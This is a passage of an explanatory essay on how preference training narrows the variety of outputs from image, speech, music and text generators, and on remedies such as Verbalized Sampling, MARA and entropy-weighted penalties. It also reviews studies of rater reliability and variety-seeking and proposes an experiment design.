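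Chen and colleagues blame biases in the reward model. In one of their examples, a generator prompted for minimalism returns an oily, overworked image, which a person scores low and HPS-v2.1 scores high. Liu, He and Li (2026) give the same explanation in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, their survey of a field that has produced more than 200 papers since mid-2025. Reward models tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes, and repeated optimization drives a generator towards them. Even a small bias can have this effect, as the mathematics of preference training implies.

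Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, D²-Align, that corrects the reward before training the generator. The reward model scores an image by comparing numerical representations of the image and the prompt. With the generator frozen, D²-Align learns a fixed shift in the prompt's representation that maximizes the scores of the generator's ordinary images. It then trains the generator on the shifted score. The researchers describe this as removing the reward model's bias. It may also work somewhat like a KL penalty, because training on a score adjusted to favor the starting model's images pushes the generator away from them less strongly.

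The methods used different numbers of training steps, which weakens the comparison between them. D²-Align and SRPO, which mostly kept or increased variety, trained the generator for 20 steps, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained it for 300. A step differs between methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but some of D²-Align's advantage could come from stopping early. *SMART* also found the large loss of diversity only when optimization went too far.

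People can see the loss of variety when they compare sets of images from different models. Chen and colleagues showed 20 evaluators sets from the original FLUX and four trained versions, and asked which model best showed the requested variety without repetition. For variety in tone, they chose the original FLUX 27% of the time, the DanceGRPO version 10% and the Flow-GRPO version 8%.

### Flat sentences and repeated ones

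The speech results look more encouraging than those for music and images, but the reason may be how the ratings were collected rather than the medium. In each round of DPO, Shin and colleagues asked people to judge speech from the current model. If the voice had developed an odd habit, raters could have marked it down in the next round. HPS-v2.1 and the Audiobox model stayed fixed while the generators changed, so nothing corrected a generator that drifted toward a style they scored too highly. An image model might keep more of its variety if it were trained on a few rounds of fresh human comparisons, and a voice might lose some after hundreds of training steps on a fixed model of naturalness.

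Comparisons of single sentences can correct a flat voice, which listeners can hear in one reading, but they can't reveal repetition across readings. Neither speech study reports whether DPO made repeated readings of a sentence more alike. Generating twenty readings of each sentence before and after training would show whether it did. The pitch range within each reading would measure prosody, and the differences between readings at the same syllable would measure variety.

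If the two figures moved in opposite directions, the voice would have become both livelier and more repetitive. A caller who hears a greeting once would only benefit, but someone listening to a ten-hour audiobook might tire of every question rising in the same way.

Rating outputs one at a time doesn't preserve all the variation within a work either, at least when a reward model does the rating. Chen and colleagues note that optimizing for the reward model HPS-v2.1 can make images overly smooth and glossy, which removes fine texture. When their evaluators compared single images from five models for detail, they chose D²-Align's 62% of the time. The evaluators could see the missing texture, but the reward model used in place of human raters had given the smooth images higher scores.

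## Attempts to restore variation, and how people rate the results

Several methods make a trained model's outputs more varied, and their developers usually report little or no loss of quality. In the best-known case, however, a language model judged the quality, and the human raters scored only how different the outputs were. That doesn't tell us whether people like the more varied outputs better. (Evaluators did prefer the detail in images from D²-Align, which also preserved variety, but they were judging fine texture.)

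Any loss in ratings might also be too small to notice. In the two-style example, raters choose A over B 55% of the time, and training at β = 0.1 leaves 88% of outputs in style A. Suppose a remedy brings that share back to 55%. Raters who compare one output from each model would choose the narrower model's output only 51.7% of the time, because the two outputs often share a style. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 3,500 comparisons, so a much smaller study would probably find no difference.

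### Asking for five answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each. In the full prompt, the user also tells the model to sample at random, either from all possible responses or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

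The idea is that a trained model has one most likely reply to every request, but for some requests that reply contains variety. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most likely reply to a request for a range of jokes is a list of different ones. In one test, a model asked to name a US state said California 95% of the time. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each, the probabilities, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each state appears in a public collection of training text.

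Zhang and colleagues tried the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The automatic score in the table is the average distance in meaning between outputs, as a percentage. The human score runs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
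| Poems, human score | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories, human score | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes, human score | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On the automatic score, outputs from Verbalized Sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as outputs requested one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also report that it improved "human evaluation scores" by 25.7%. This figure matches the rise for poems from 1.90 to 2.39, so it reflects how much more varied people found the poems. The result confirms that people can see the extra variety, but it isn't evidence that they enjoyed the poems more, since two dull poems about unrelated subjects would also get a high score.

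Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quality, typically scoring poems in the 60s. The standard prompt lowered these scores by about 4 points for smaller models and 3 for larger ones. Two elaborate versions of the prompt mostly avoided this loss. One has the model reason before it answers, and the other asks for more responses over several turns.

Another prominent figure, that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, comes from poems by Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8, or 24% of the base model's score, after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was still about 30 after DPO.

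So preference training had not erased the model's ability to write varied poems, although the usual prompt rarely produced them. But the regained variety may differ from the base model's, because a model that writes five poems in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them.

### Do the probabilities matter?

Most of the improvement in the automatic scores comes from asking for a list. A plain request for five jokes achieves 89% of the gain, and plain list requests achieve 66% for poems and 59% for stories. The human scores are more favorable to Verbalized Sampling. For stories, people noticed almost no extra variety from a plain list, but they noticed some when the prompt also asked for probabilities, as Verbalized Sampling does.

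A later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent benefit from the probabilities. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o on 92 open-ended questions, such as a request for a funny joke. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. In this test, 100% would take 200 different answers with perfect scores, so 50 answers could get at most 25%.

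With 50 answers per question, asking the model for every answer it could think of scored 10.0% for Llama and 11.0% for GPT-4o. An adapted version of the Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 9.1% for Llama and 7.3% for GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues removed only the request for probabilities from that prompt, it scored 8.9% and 7.3%, so asking for probabilities made almost no difference. They conclude that the method performs "similarly (if not worse than)" a plain request for all answers.

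The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The adapted prompt asked for all possible responses instead of five, and Liu and colleagues' measure counts quality as well as variety. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, so a test with only two models may miss some of the benefit. Still, asking for several jokes provides most of the added variety.

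Long lists contain more distinct answers, but the answers score lower on quality. On questions from real users, with a model picked at random for each question, asking for one answer at a time produced 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all answers at once produced 27.8 distinct answers, with an average quality of 3.7. Quality also fell from the start of a list to the end. A reward model gave these scores, and answers in lists were much shorter, so part of the drop may reflect length.

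### Changing what training rewards

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues, who argued that the usual training objective leads to collapse, propose a different reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), aims to make every good output equally likely:

1. The model generates a group of outputs for a prompt, and each gets a reward.
2. Outputs whose reward passes a threshold count as good.
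3. The good output that the reference model is most likely to produce becomes the anchor, $z$.
4. Every other good output $y$ gets a new reward, $r(z) + \beta\ln[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$.
5. The remaining outputs keep their rewards, and training continues as usual.

Suppose the reference model is 15 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another. At β = 0.1, the rarer solution's reward goes up by $0.1 \times \ln 15$, or about 0.27. At the optimum, this multiplies its probability by 15 relative to the other solution, which cancels the 15-to-1 ratio in the reference model.

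Step 4 also removes small differences in reward. If raters preferred one style to another 55 to 45 and both passed the threshold, the two would become equally common, so the threshold determines which preferences count as quality and which as taste. The threshold also has to exclude every bad output, because the method makes a clumsy sentence that passes as likely as a natural one.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity "with no loss in quality" in molecular design and on language tasks with and without checkable answers. A program can confirm that quality held up where answers are checkable. For open-ended writing, the claim depends on who or what judged the quality, and only human judges could show whether people liked the results.

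*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes the pairs it compares. The model writes a pool of responses to each prompt (100 in one experiment), and a reward model scores them. The method then contrasts the rarest of the high-scoring responses with the most common of the low-scoring ones, whereas standard training would contrast the best response with the worst. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the cutoff is 20% of that range, the chosen response must score at least 8 and the rejected one at most 2.

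This selection adds information that a rater comparing two coffee jokes doesn't have, namely which of them the model tells all the time.

In one test, the model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B, the starting model, chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Training with the new pairs increased diversity by up to 30% over the starting model and up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO. A reward model also rated the results higher in quality than those of ordinary DPO. But there is little to dislike in a name, a city and a job, so fiction is a harder test of quality. For fiction, Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

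*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that directly rewards differences between answers. One model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer above a quality threshold earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages, because a model can otherwise score well on diversity by producing strange answers. The average distance between answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest version of Lanchantin and colleagues' method.

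A reward model set the quality threshold during training. The trained model's accuracy on general tests such as school mathematics was 7 percentage points higher than with the older method. It therefore remained competent, but these tests don't measure whether readers enjoyed its stories.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the penalty and leave the rewards alone. The ordinary KL penalty combines two terms:

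$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the model produces outputs that the reference model considers unlikely. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, α, so that a developer can ask for more variety without tying the model more closely to its starting point. The optimum becomes

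$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. In the two-style example with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces style A's share from 88% to 73%, and raising it to 1 reduces the share to 55%, which matches the raters' split. Ordinary training at β = 1 also matches the split, but only if the reference model uses both styles equally often. If the reference model used A 90% of the time, ordinary training at β = 1 would give 92% A, while the separated penalty with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give 60%.

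Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and had it write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After ordinary DPO, the model often gave the doctor the same name from story to story. A common remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens. This made the stories more varied but filled some of them with nonsense words. With α set to twice β, the stories were about as varied as at the higher temperature but had far fewer nonsense words.

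Models judged quality here too. GPT-4o mini compared answers to 500 requests, mostly about programming, business and software, and a reward model scored responses. The separated penalty reduced quality less than a higher temperature did. These measures are weak evidence of whether readers preferred the more varied stories.

Quality started to fall at high values of α, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and matching the raters' split exactly. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings may be one reason. Raters disagree about 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement is probably error, so a model that reproduces their split would reproduce their mistakes as well as their tastes.

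### Training on what many people say

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories, but the training examples came from a small number of language models. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers from tens of thousands of people, and the models' variation moved towards the human level.

One experiment used three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a type of respondent, for example by age, sex, region and education, and then asked a survey question. Before training, the models' median collision ratios ranged from 0.99 to 2.92, where 1 means that two of a model's answers match as often as two respondents' answers do. After training on all the data, they ranged from 0.99 to 1.02. About 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model within 10% of the human level. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1, and one model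 went from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

The researchers also measured how much of the models' probability would have to move between answers to match the respondents' proportions. The typical amount fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. The models had learned much of what people answer, as well as how much people's answers differ.

Another experiment used Python programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Here some models began with too much variation.

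| Model | Collision ratio, before and after | Valid programs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 → 0.97 | 99.0% → 91.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 → 0.97 | 94.8% → 91.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.84 → 1.00 | 13.5% → 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.74 → 0.92 | 43.1% → 67.4% |

The two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more in structure than people's did, so training for maximum variety would have moved both models further from the human level. This comparison counts only valid programs, and much of the models' output wasn't valid Python. The larger model's default reasoning mode may account for some of the failures.

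In surveys, maximum variety would mean equal numbers of yes and no answers whatever the public thinks. In music, listeners' ratings fell when researchers doubled a performance's timing deviations. With Verbalized Sampling, asking for less and less probable responses keeps raising the diversity score, so the method has no natural stopping point, but human variation would provide one.

The human level of variation makes most sense as a target where several answers are good and people differ in taste or opinion. It isn't right for everything, because people also repeat clichés and factual errors. A model's answers about when a war ended, for example, should vary less than the public's. Matching people also doesn't guarantee higher ratings, since listeners rated quantized timing as highly as a human performance. Skobelev and colleagues measured how closely the models matched people but didn't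 measure how well anyone liked the results.

It also requires many people's responses to the same prompt. Surveys and programming contests supply these, but few story prompts have thousands of human answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) instead use the variety of ordinary training text. They label each document with features such as its topic and the people in it, and the base model learns to write the labels before the text. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to respond given the labels, but doesn't train its choice of labels. When someone asks for a story, the model first picks labels from the wide range it learned earlier.

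On stories, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a standard fine-tuned model and its base model, measured by having a language model classify features such as genre and location. Springer and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning on more examples made stories less varied, whereas Skobelev and colleagues' models came closer to human variation with more data. Both results make sense if fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its training examples, which vary little in typical instruction data and widely in a survey of the public.

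## Whether ratings track how much people appreciate variation

Most of the evidence about musical timing comes from ratings, but a few researchers have also recorded what listeners did. In one experiment, music students rated exact timing as highly as slightly uneven timing but moved their heads less when the timing was exact. Ratings also change when the same person rates the same thing again. And someone who compares only two outputs can't express a preference for variety across fifty outputs.

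### Head movement during the 2016 experiment

The people who rated funk and swing clips for Senn and colleagues wore headphones with a table-tennis ball on top. Two cameras tracked the ball, and Kilchenmann and Senn calculated how strongly each person's head moved in time with the music. The listeners knew about the cameras, but nobody told them that the researchers would measure their movement.

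Kilchenmann and Senn expected the original performance to produce the most movement, and it didn't. The table gives the experts' average movement on a logarithmic scale, for each size of timing deviation as a percentage of the original. (They heard the original twice.)

| Size of deviations | Experts' head movement |
|---|---|
| 0% (quantized) | 2.93 |
| 20% | 2.97 |
| 40% | 3.34 |
| 60% | 3.12 |
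| 80% | 3.08 |
| 100% (original) | 3.15 and 3.19 |
| 120% | 3.29 |
| 140% | 3.17 |
| 160% | 3.01 |
| 180% | 3.29 |
| 200% | 3.32 |

Experts moved most when the timing deviations were 40% of their original size. They moved 0.42 standard deviations more to this version than to the quantized one, a small to medium effect. They moved almost as much to the loosest version, 0.41 standard deviations more than to the quantized one. Their movement to the original performance did not differ reliably from their movement to the quantized version. Changing the timing had no measurable effect on how much non-experts moved.

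The experts' results support the idea that a little unevenness makes people move, but the figures are very erratic. Movement drops at 160% and recovers at 180%, which no theory of groove predicts, so chance probably contributed. The researchers also chose between two measures of movement after seeing which one varied more, although the two were closely correlated. The 40% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

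Head movement may not measure enjoyment. Experts moved a lot to the loosest timing (200%), yet listeners gave those clips the worst ratings. A bassist who saw the results suggested that the experts were nodding to keep track of an unclear beat. That could explain the movement at 200%, but not at 40%, where the beat is easy to follow.

Experts reported a strong urge to move when they heard the quantized clips, but they didn't move much, and Senn and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation. One of the four statements behind the urge-to-move score was about the listener's own head moving with the rhythm, so people were partly describing the behavior that the cameras recorded. Even so, the correlation between the score and the measured movement was only 0.15, so either one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Senn and colleagues report no correlation between movement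 and enjoyment.

This low correlation doesn't quite show that people misjudge their own reactions, because it combines listeners who nod along to everything with listeners who hardly ever move. Those habits could hide a closer match between movement and ratings within each person. A better analysis would test whether each listener moved more to the clips they rated higher.

### Pupils, tapping and preference

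Pupils widen when people make a mental effort. Skaansar and colleagues (2019), in *Microtiming and Mental Effort*, measured the pupils of professional jazz musicians and nonmusicians while the bass played up to 80 ms before or after the drums. With larger gaps between the instruments, participants' pupils were wider and their finger tapping was less steady. Adding a regular hi-hat narrowed their pupils and steadied their tapping.

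In this experiment, the physical measures mostly matched what people preferred. Listeners liked the exactly timed grooves better than the displaced ones, and they liked a late bass better than an early one. This fits Merker's argument that straying notes make the beat harder to predict. In the 2017 experiment, moving the bass by 24 ms had no measurable effect on ratings. The largest gap here was more than three times that, so it isn't surprising that people noticed.

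However, listeners did not prefer exact timing in the condition that most closely resembled real music. If that exception holds up, tests with simplified rhythms may overstate how much people like exact timing in finished recordings.

Wider pupils can show that uneven timing takes more effort to listen to, and tapping can show that it is harder to follow. But wider pupils don't show that someone is having a bad time, because people enjoy many things that take effort, including crosswords and difficult novels. To find out whether the effort is worthwhile, researchers still have to ask people or watch what they choose.

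### What musicians say and what they rate highly

Datseris and colleagues played jazz professionals original piano solos and versions quantized to remove timing deviations, without saying which was which. The professionals gave the quantized versions higher swing ratings. Kilchenmann and Senn, however, quote the jazz pianist Fred Hersch on metronomic time "that's correct, but doesn't make you want to dance".

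These findings conflict less than they seem to. Some of the musicians' remarks are about playing, not listening. One compares playing with a good partner to walking arm in arm, and a person can enjoy adjusting to a partner even if the audience hears no benefit. Others talk about playing ahead of the beat or behind it, a steady placement that the quantized solos preserved. Hersch was talking about wanting to dance, which is closer to head movement than to a swing rating, and the experts did move less to exact timing than to the 40% version.

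Musicians can also be right that timing matters even when they can't say what they like about it, as with the late downbeats. So their beliefs are a good source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses requires ratings from people who don't know which version they are hearing.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. When Philip Converse asked the same people about political issues months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators do the same in preference training, and that developers should check whether annotators have a preference before combining their answers.

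Their evidence includes PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One person greeted a chatbot with "Hello" on three occasions, got the same reply each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference, and 32% as preferences the person seemed to form on the spot. In one example of the latter, an annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

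The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The label also depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges people could have a preference about. PRISM collected responses from several models to the same opening message, so a standard greeting's score might have varied with the quality of the alternatives. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one.

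Non-attitudes are likely for small differences in timing, since non-experts' irritation scores barely changed over a wide range of deviations. If people with no preference chose at random, they would only push the result towards an even split, but if a few of them rely on something irrelevant, they can bias it. Suppose none of 100 listeners cares which of two styles they hear. Ninety choose at random, and the other ten always pick style A because its recordings are slightly louder. Style A then gets about 55% of the choices, and training on those choices at β = 0.1 would make 88% of outputs style A.

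Letting people answer "no preference" would reduce this problem. So would repeating some comparisons with the loudness reversed, to see whether people's choices changed with the loudness.

### How well ratings repeat

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured the reliability of individual raters. They took 100 pairs of chatbot responses and had 94 people score them out of 100. Some read the text, and others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. The reliability of a single rater was 0.312 for audio and 0.241 for text. These figures estimate the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from chance.

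Averaging several raters improves reliability. If one rater has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of $k$ raters has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

With about nine raters, reliability rises to 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. But many preference datasets, including PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, have only one rater per prompt. A reward model can still learn from them by combining thousands of prompts, as long as the rating errors are unrelated to any feature of the responses.

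Single-rater reliability can be low because people disagree, even if they all answered carefully. If half the raters love jokes in a reply and the other half hate them, reliability will be low even if everyone is certain. Averaging nine people's ratings would then give a stable score that describes none of them.

Readers and listeners also agreed on the better response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement may be due to unreliable choices, because the reliability figures describe scores across all 200 responses, and the choice between two answers to one prompt may be less reliable. Still, the result is a good reason not to train a voice on preferences collected from readers.

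These figures don't show whether one person would make the same choice twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with ten people, who repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. We would expect this level of agreement from someone who picks their favorite 80% of the time, because $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

People preferred the same answer the second time in 74% of comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it only slightly better. The 59% figure comes from 29 comparisons, too few to distinguish it from an even split. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, so chance agreement would be below 50%. The margin of error for the overall agreement rate is at least 11 percentage points.

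The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, and the participants judged answers to their own questions. Listeners comparing two takes of the same song with slightly different timing would probably answer less consistently. If so, having a listener rate each pair once would be a poor guide to what that listener likes, although the average over many listeners could still be accurate.

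### Choosing one thing or several

Even perfectly reliable comparisons would leave out the value of variety. Suppose Anna thinks joke A is worth 10 points and joke B 9, but hearing either one again is worth only half as much. For her, hearing both jokes is worth 19 points, while hearing A twice is worth 15. Ben gives the jokes the same scores as Anna but enjoys A just as much the second time, so hearing it twice is worth 20 points to him. Both choose A whenever they compare it with B, so no reward model could learn from their comparisons that Anna wants variety and Ben doesn't.

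Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o infer why people had preferred one chatbot's answer to another's in 18,319 comparisons. It identified clarity as a reason in 48% of cases and innovation in 5%. The difference is partly because many of the questions were technical, and innovation was a more common reason in writing and the arts. But even when people prefer an answer for its originality, they are comparing it with only one alternative, and it could still be the answer the model gives everybody.

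In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, Simonson (1990) had people choose snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose one each day.

Real purchases show a similar pattern. Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found in supermarket data that people who bought more yogurt at once were more likely to include flavors they didn't usually buy, but also more likely to stick to their regular brand. People can therefore want more variety in one respect and less in another. For example, a reader might want a new plot each time but the same plain prose style.

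The effect also appears in hiring. *The isolated choice effect* reports that people chose more gender-diverse groups when they made several hiring decisions together than when they made each one separately. Someone making a single decision doesn't see the group the decisions add up to.

A similar difference appears when AI systems choose for people. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, had 348 people pick films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, then had language models pick for them. The models' selections were less varied when they chose items one at a time than when they chose them all together. The study compared people's choices with the models' but didn't measure how much anyone enjoyed the selections, so it can't show whether the less varied ones were worse.

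### Wanting variety and wanting the same song again

People who choose several snacks in advance tend to expect to want more variety than they do when the time comes. *Is variety the spice of life?* calls this diversification bias and cites Read and Loewenstein (1995) among the researchers who found it. Someone buying yogurt for the week might add other flavors to the usual strawberry, then wish on Thursday for another strawberry one. This research suggests that choosing several things at once does not necessarily reveal people's taste for variety more accurately than single choices do.

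Asking raters to choose between sets of outputs could therefore overcorrect. If people pick ten varied stories over ten similar ones, some of them may wrongly expect the similar ones to bore them. Their choice is still informative, because raters can see repetition only when they compare sets. But it should be checked against how much they enjoy the stories when they read them.

People also return repeatedly to songs, snacks and works of art they like, as *Is variety the spice of life?* points out. According to its subtitle, the value of variety depends on how fast people consume things. By that logic, someone who asks a model for one bedtime story a week may not mind similar plots, while someone who asks for thirty story ideas in an afternoon would soon notice them.

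Someone who replays a favorite song won't necessarily like a repetitive model. The listener picked that song from thousands and can stop whenever it gets boring, whereas a user who asks for a new joke and gets the old one has chosen neither the joke nor the repetition. Familiarity can also increase liking, so it isn't obvious whether people who see many outputs from one model would come to like its recurring patterns or tire of them.

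Even if every user were happy, variety could still matter to people who see what many users produce, such as the readers of the short stories in Doshi and Hauser's study.

### Similar options hide differences in taste

Comparisons can reveal a preference for a quality only if at least one of the options has it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can hide people's preferences. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among four responses to everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice. The researchers had selected three of the responses to represent different values. For example, responses ranged from traditional and religious to secular on one scale, and from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression on another.

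People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

This figure probably understates users' satisfaction because the main analysis left out the cases in which people preferred the fourth option, an ordinary response from a Llama model, to all the specially selected ones. The values are also much broader than the stylistic differences in a story or a drum take.

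The more important result for preference training is that the options raters see can lack variety. Developers usually sample several responses from a model and ask people to choose. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses at a time, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" increased this to 60%.

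They then tested whether training could teach a model to favor any one of these values. Models fine-tuned on ordinarily sampled responses beat the original in only about half of the comparisons, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the more diverse responses won about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from each kind of data but doesn't measure what people like.

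Ratings could therefore fail to reveal how narrow a model's output is. If a music generator always plays in exact time, listeners can only compare exactly timed takes, and someone who would love a looser one has no way to show it. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help. In the experiment by Shin and colleagues, fresh human comparisons kept a Korean voice natural, but only because the model still produced some lively readings for listeners to choose.

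The survey led to a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Developers can use it to see where people disagree, which is impossible with one rater per prompt. They may not be able to tell why, because a 60:40 split can come from raters who are nearly indifferent or from raters with firm but opposite tastes. Asking the same raters again would distinguish these cases. If all of them were nearly indifferent, only 52% would give the same answer twice ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), whereas all of them would if their tastes were firm.

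If tastes differ, a model personalized to what each person usually likes may preserve those differences but still give each person less variety. In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, Matz and colleagues found that a generic model's selections were more mainstream than people's own by 2.2 standard deviations. A model given a summary of the person's past chats chose less popular items than the person did. But by one of two measures, its selections covered a slightly narrower range than the person's own (0.18 standard deviations), while the generic model's covered a wider one.

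### Testing the same people in four ways

A single experiment could separate these explanations if the same people compared pairs, chose sets, listened repeatedly and made free choices. The material could be short piano pieces in two styles, A and B, that differ only in timing. Style A would be the one most people pick in a single comparison. For text, the two styles could be the kind of plot a model writes most often and a kind it rarely writes.

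The experiment would have four parts:

- **Free choice.** For two weeks, people use a music app that offers pieces in both styles without labels, and the app records what they finish, skip and replay.
- **Repeated listening.** They spend one week with a playlist entirely in style A and one with a mixed playlist, in random order, and rate their enjoyment every day.
- **Pairs.** They compare 20 pieces in both styles, with the option of no preference, and repeat the comparisons a week later.
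- **Sets.** They choose a playlist for the following week: all A, all B or mixed.

Free choice should come first, because comparing pairs would teach people to listen for the difference. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results.

| Explanation | Pairs | Sets | Repeated listening | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like A better | A both times | All A | All A stays ahead | Mostly A |
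| They have no preference | Ties or changed answers | No pattern | No difference | No pattern |
| Their tastes differ | Each person repeats their own choice | Each person's favorite | Depends on the person | Each person's favorite |
| They want variety | A both times | Mixed | Mixed moves ahead | Both styles |
| They overestimate their wish for variety | A both times | Mixed | All A stays ahead | Mostly A |
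| They like A at first but tire of it | A both times | All A | All A falls behind | A first, then more B |

Preference training normally uses only one of these tasks, pairs, and four of the six rows have the same entry for it. The other three tasks distinguish people who would be happy with a narrow model from people who would miss the variety.

The experiment would need about 780 independent comparisons to tell a 55% preference from an even split. That is 20 pairs each for 39 people, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so it would need more people than that. Detecting a gradual loss of enjoyment over a week would probably take even more. If many people dropped out during the weeks of listening, the researchers would also have to check whether the bored ones had left first.

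People can produce a mixed playlist by chance, without wanting variety. If they filled a three-piece playlist by choosing between A and B at random each time, it would be mixed 75% of the time. If they picked at random from the four possible combinations, it would be mixed 50% of the time. The researchers should therefore compare people's choices with what chance would produce in the same task.
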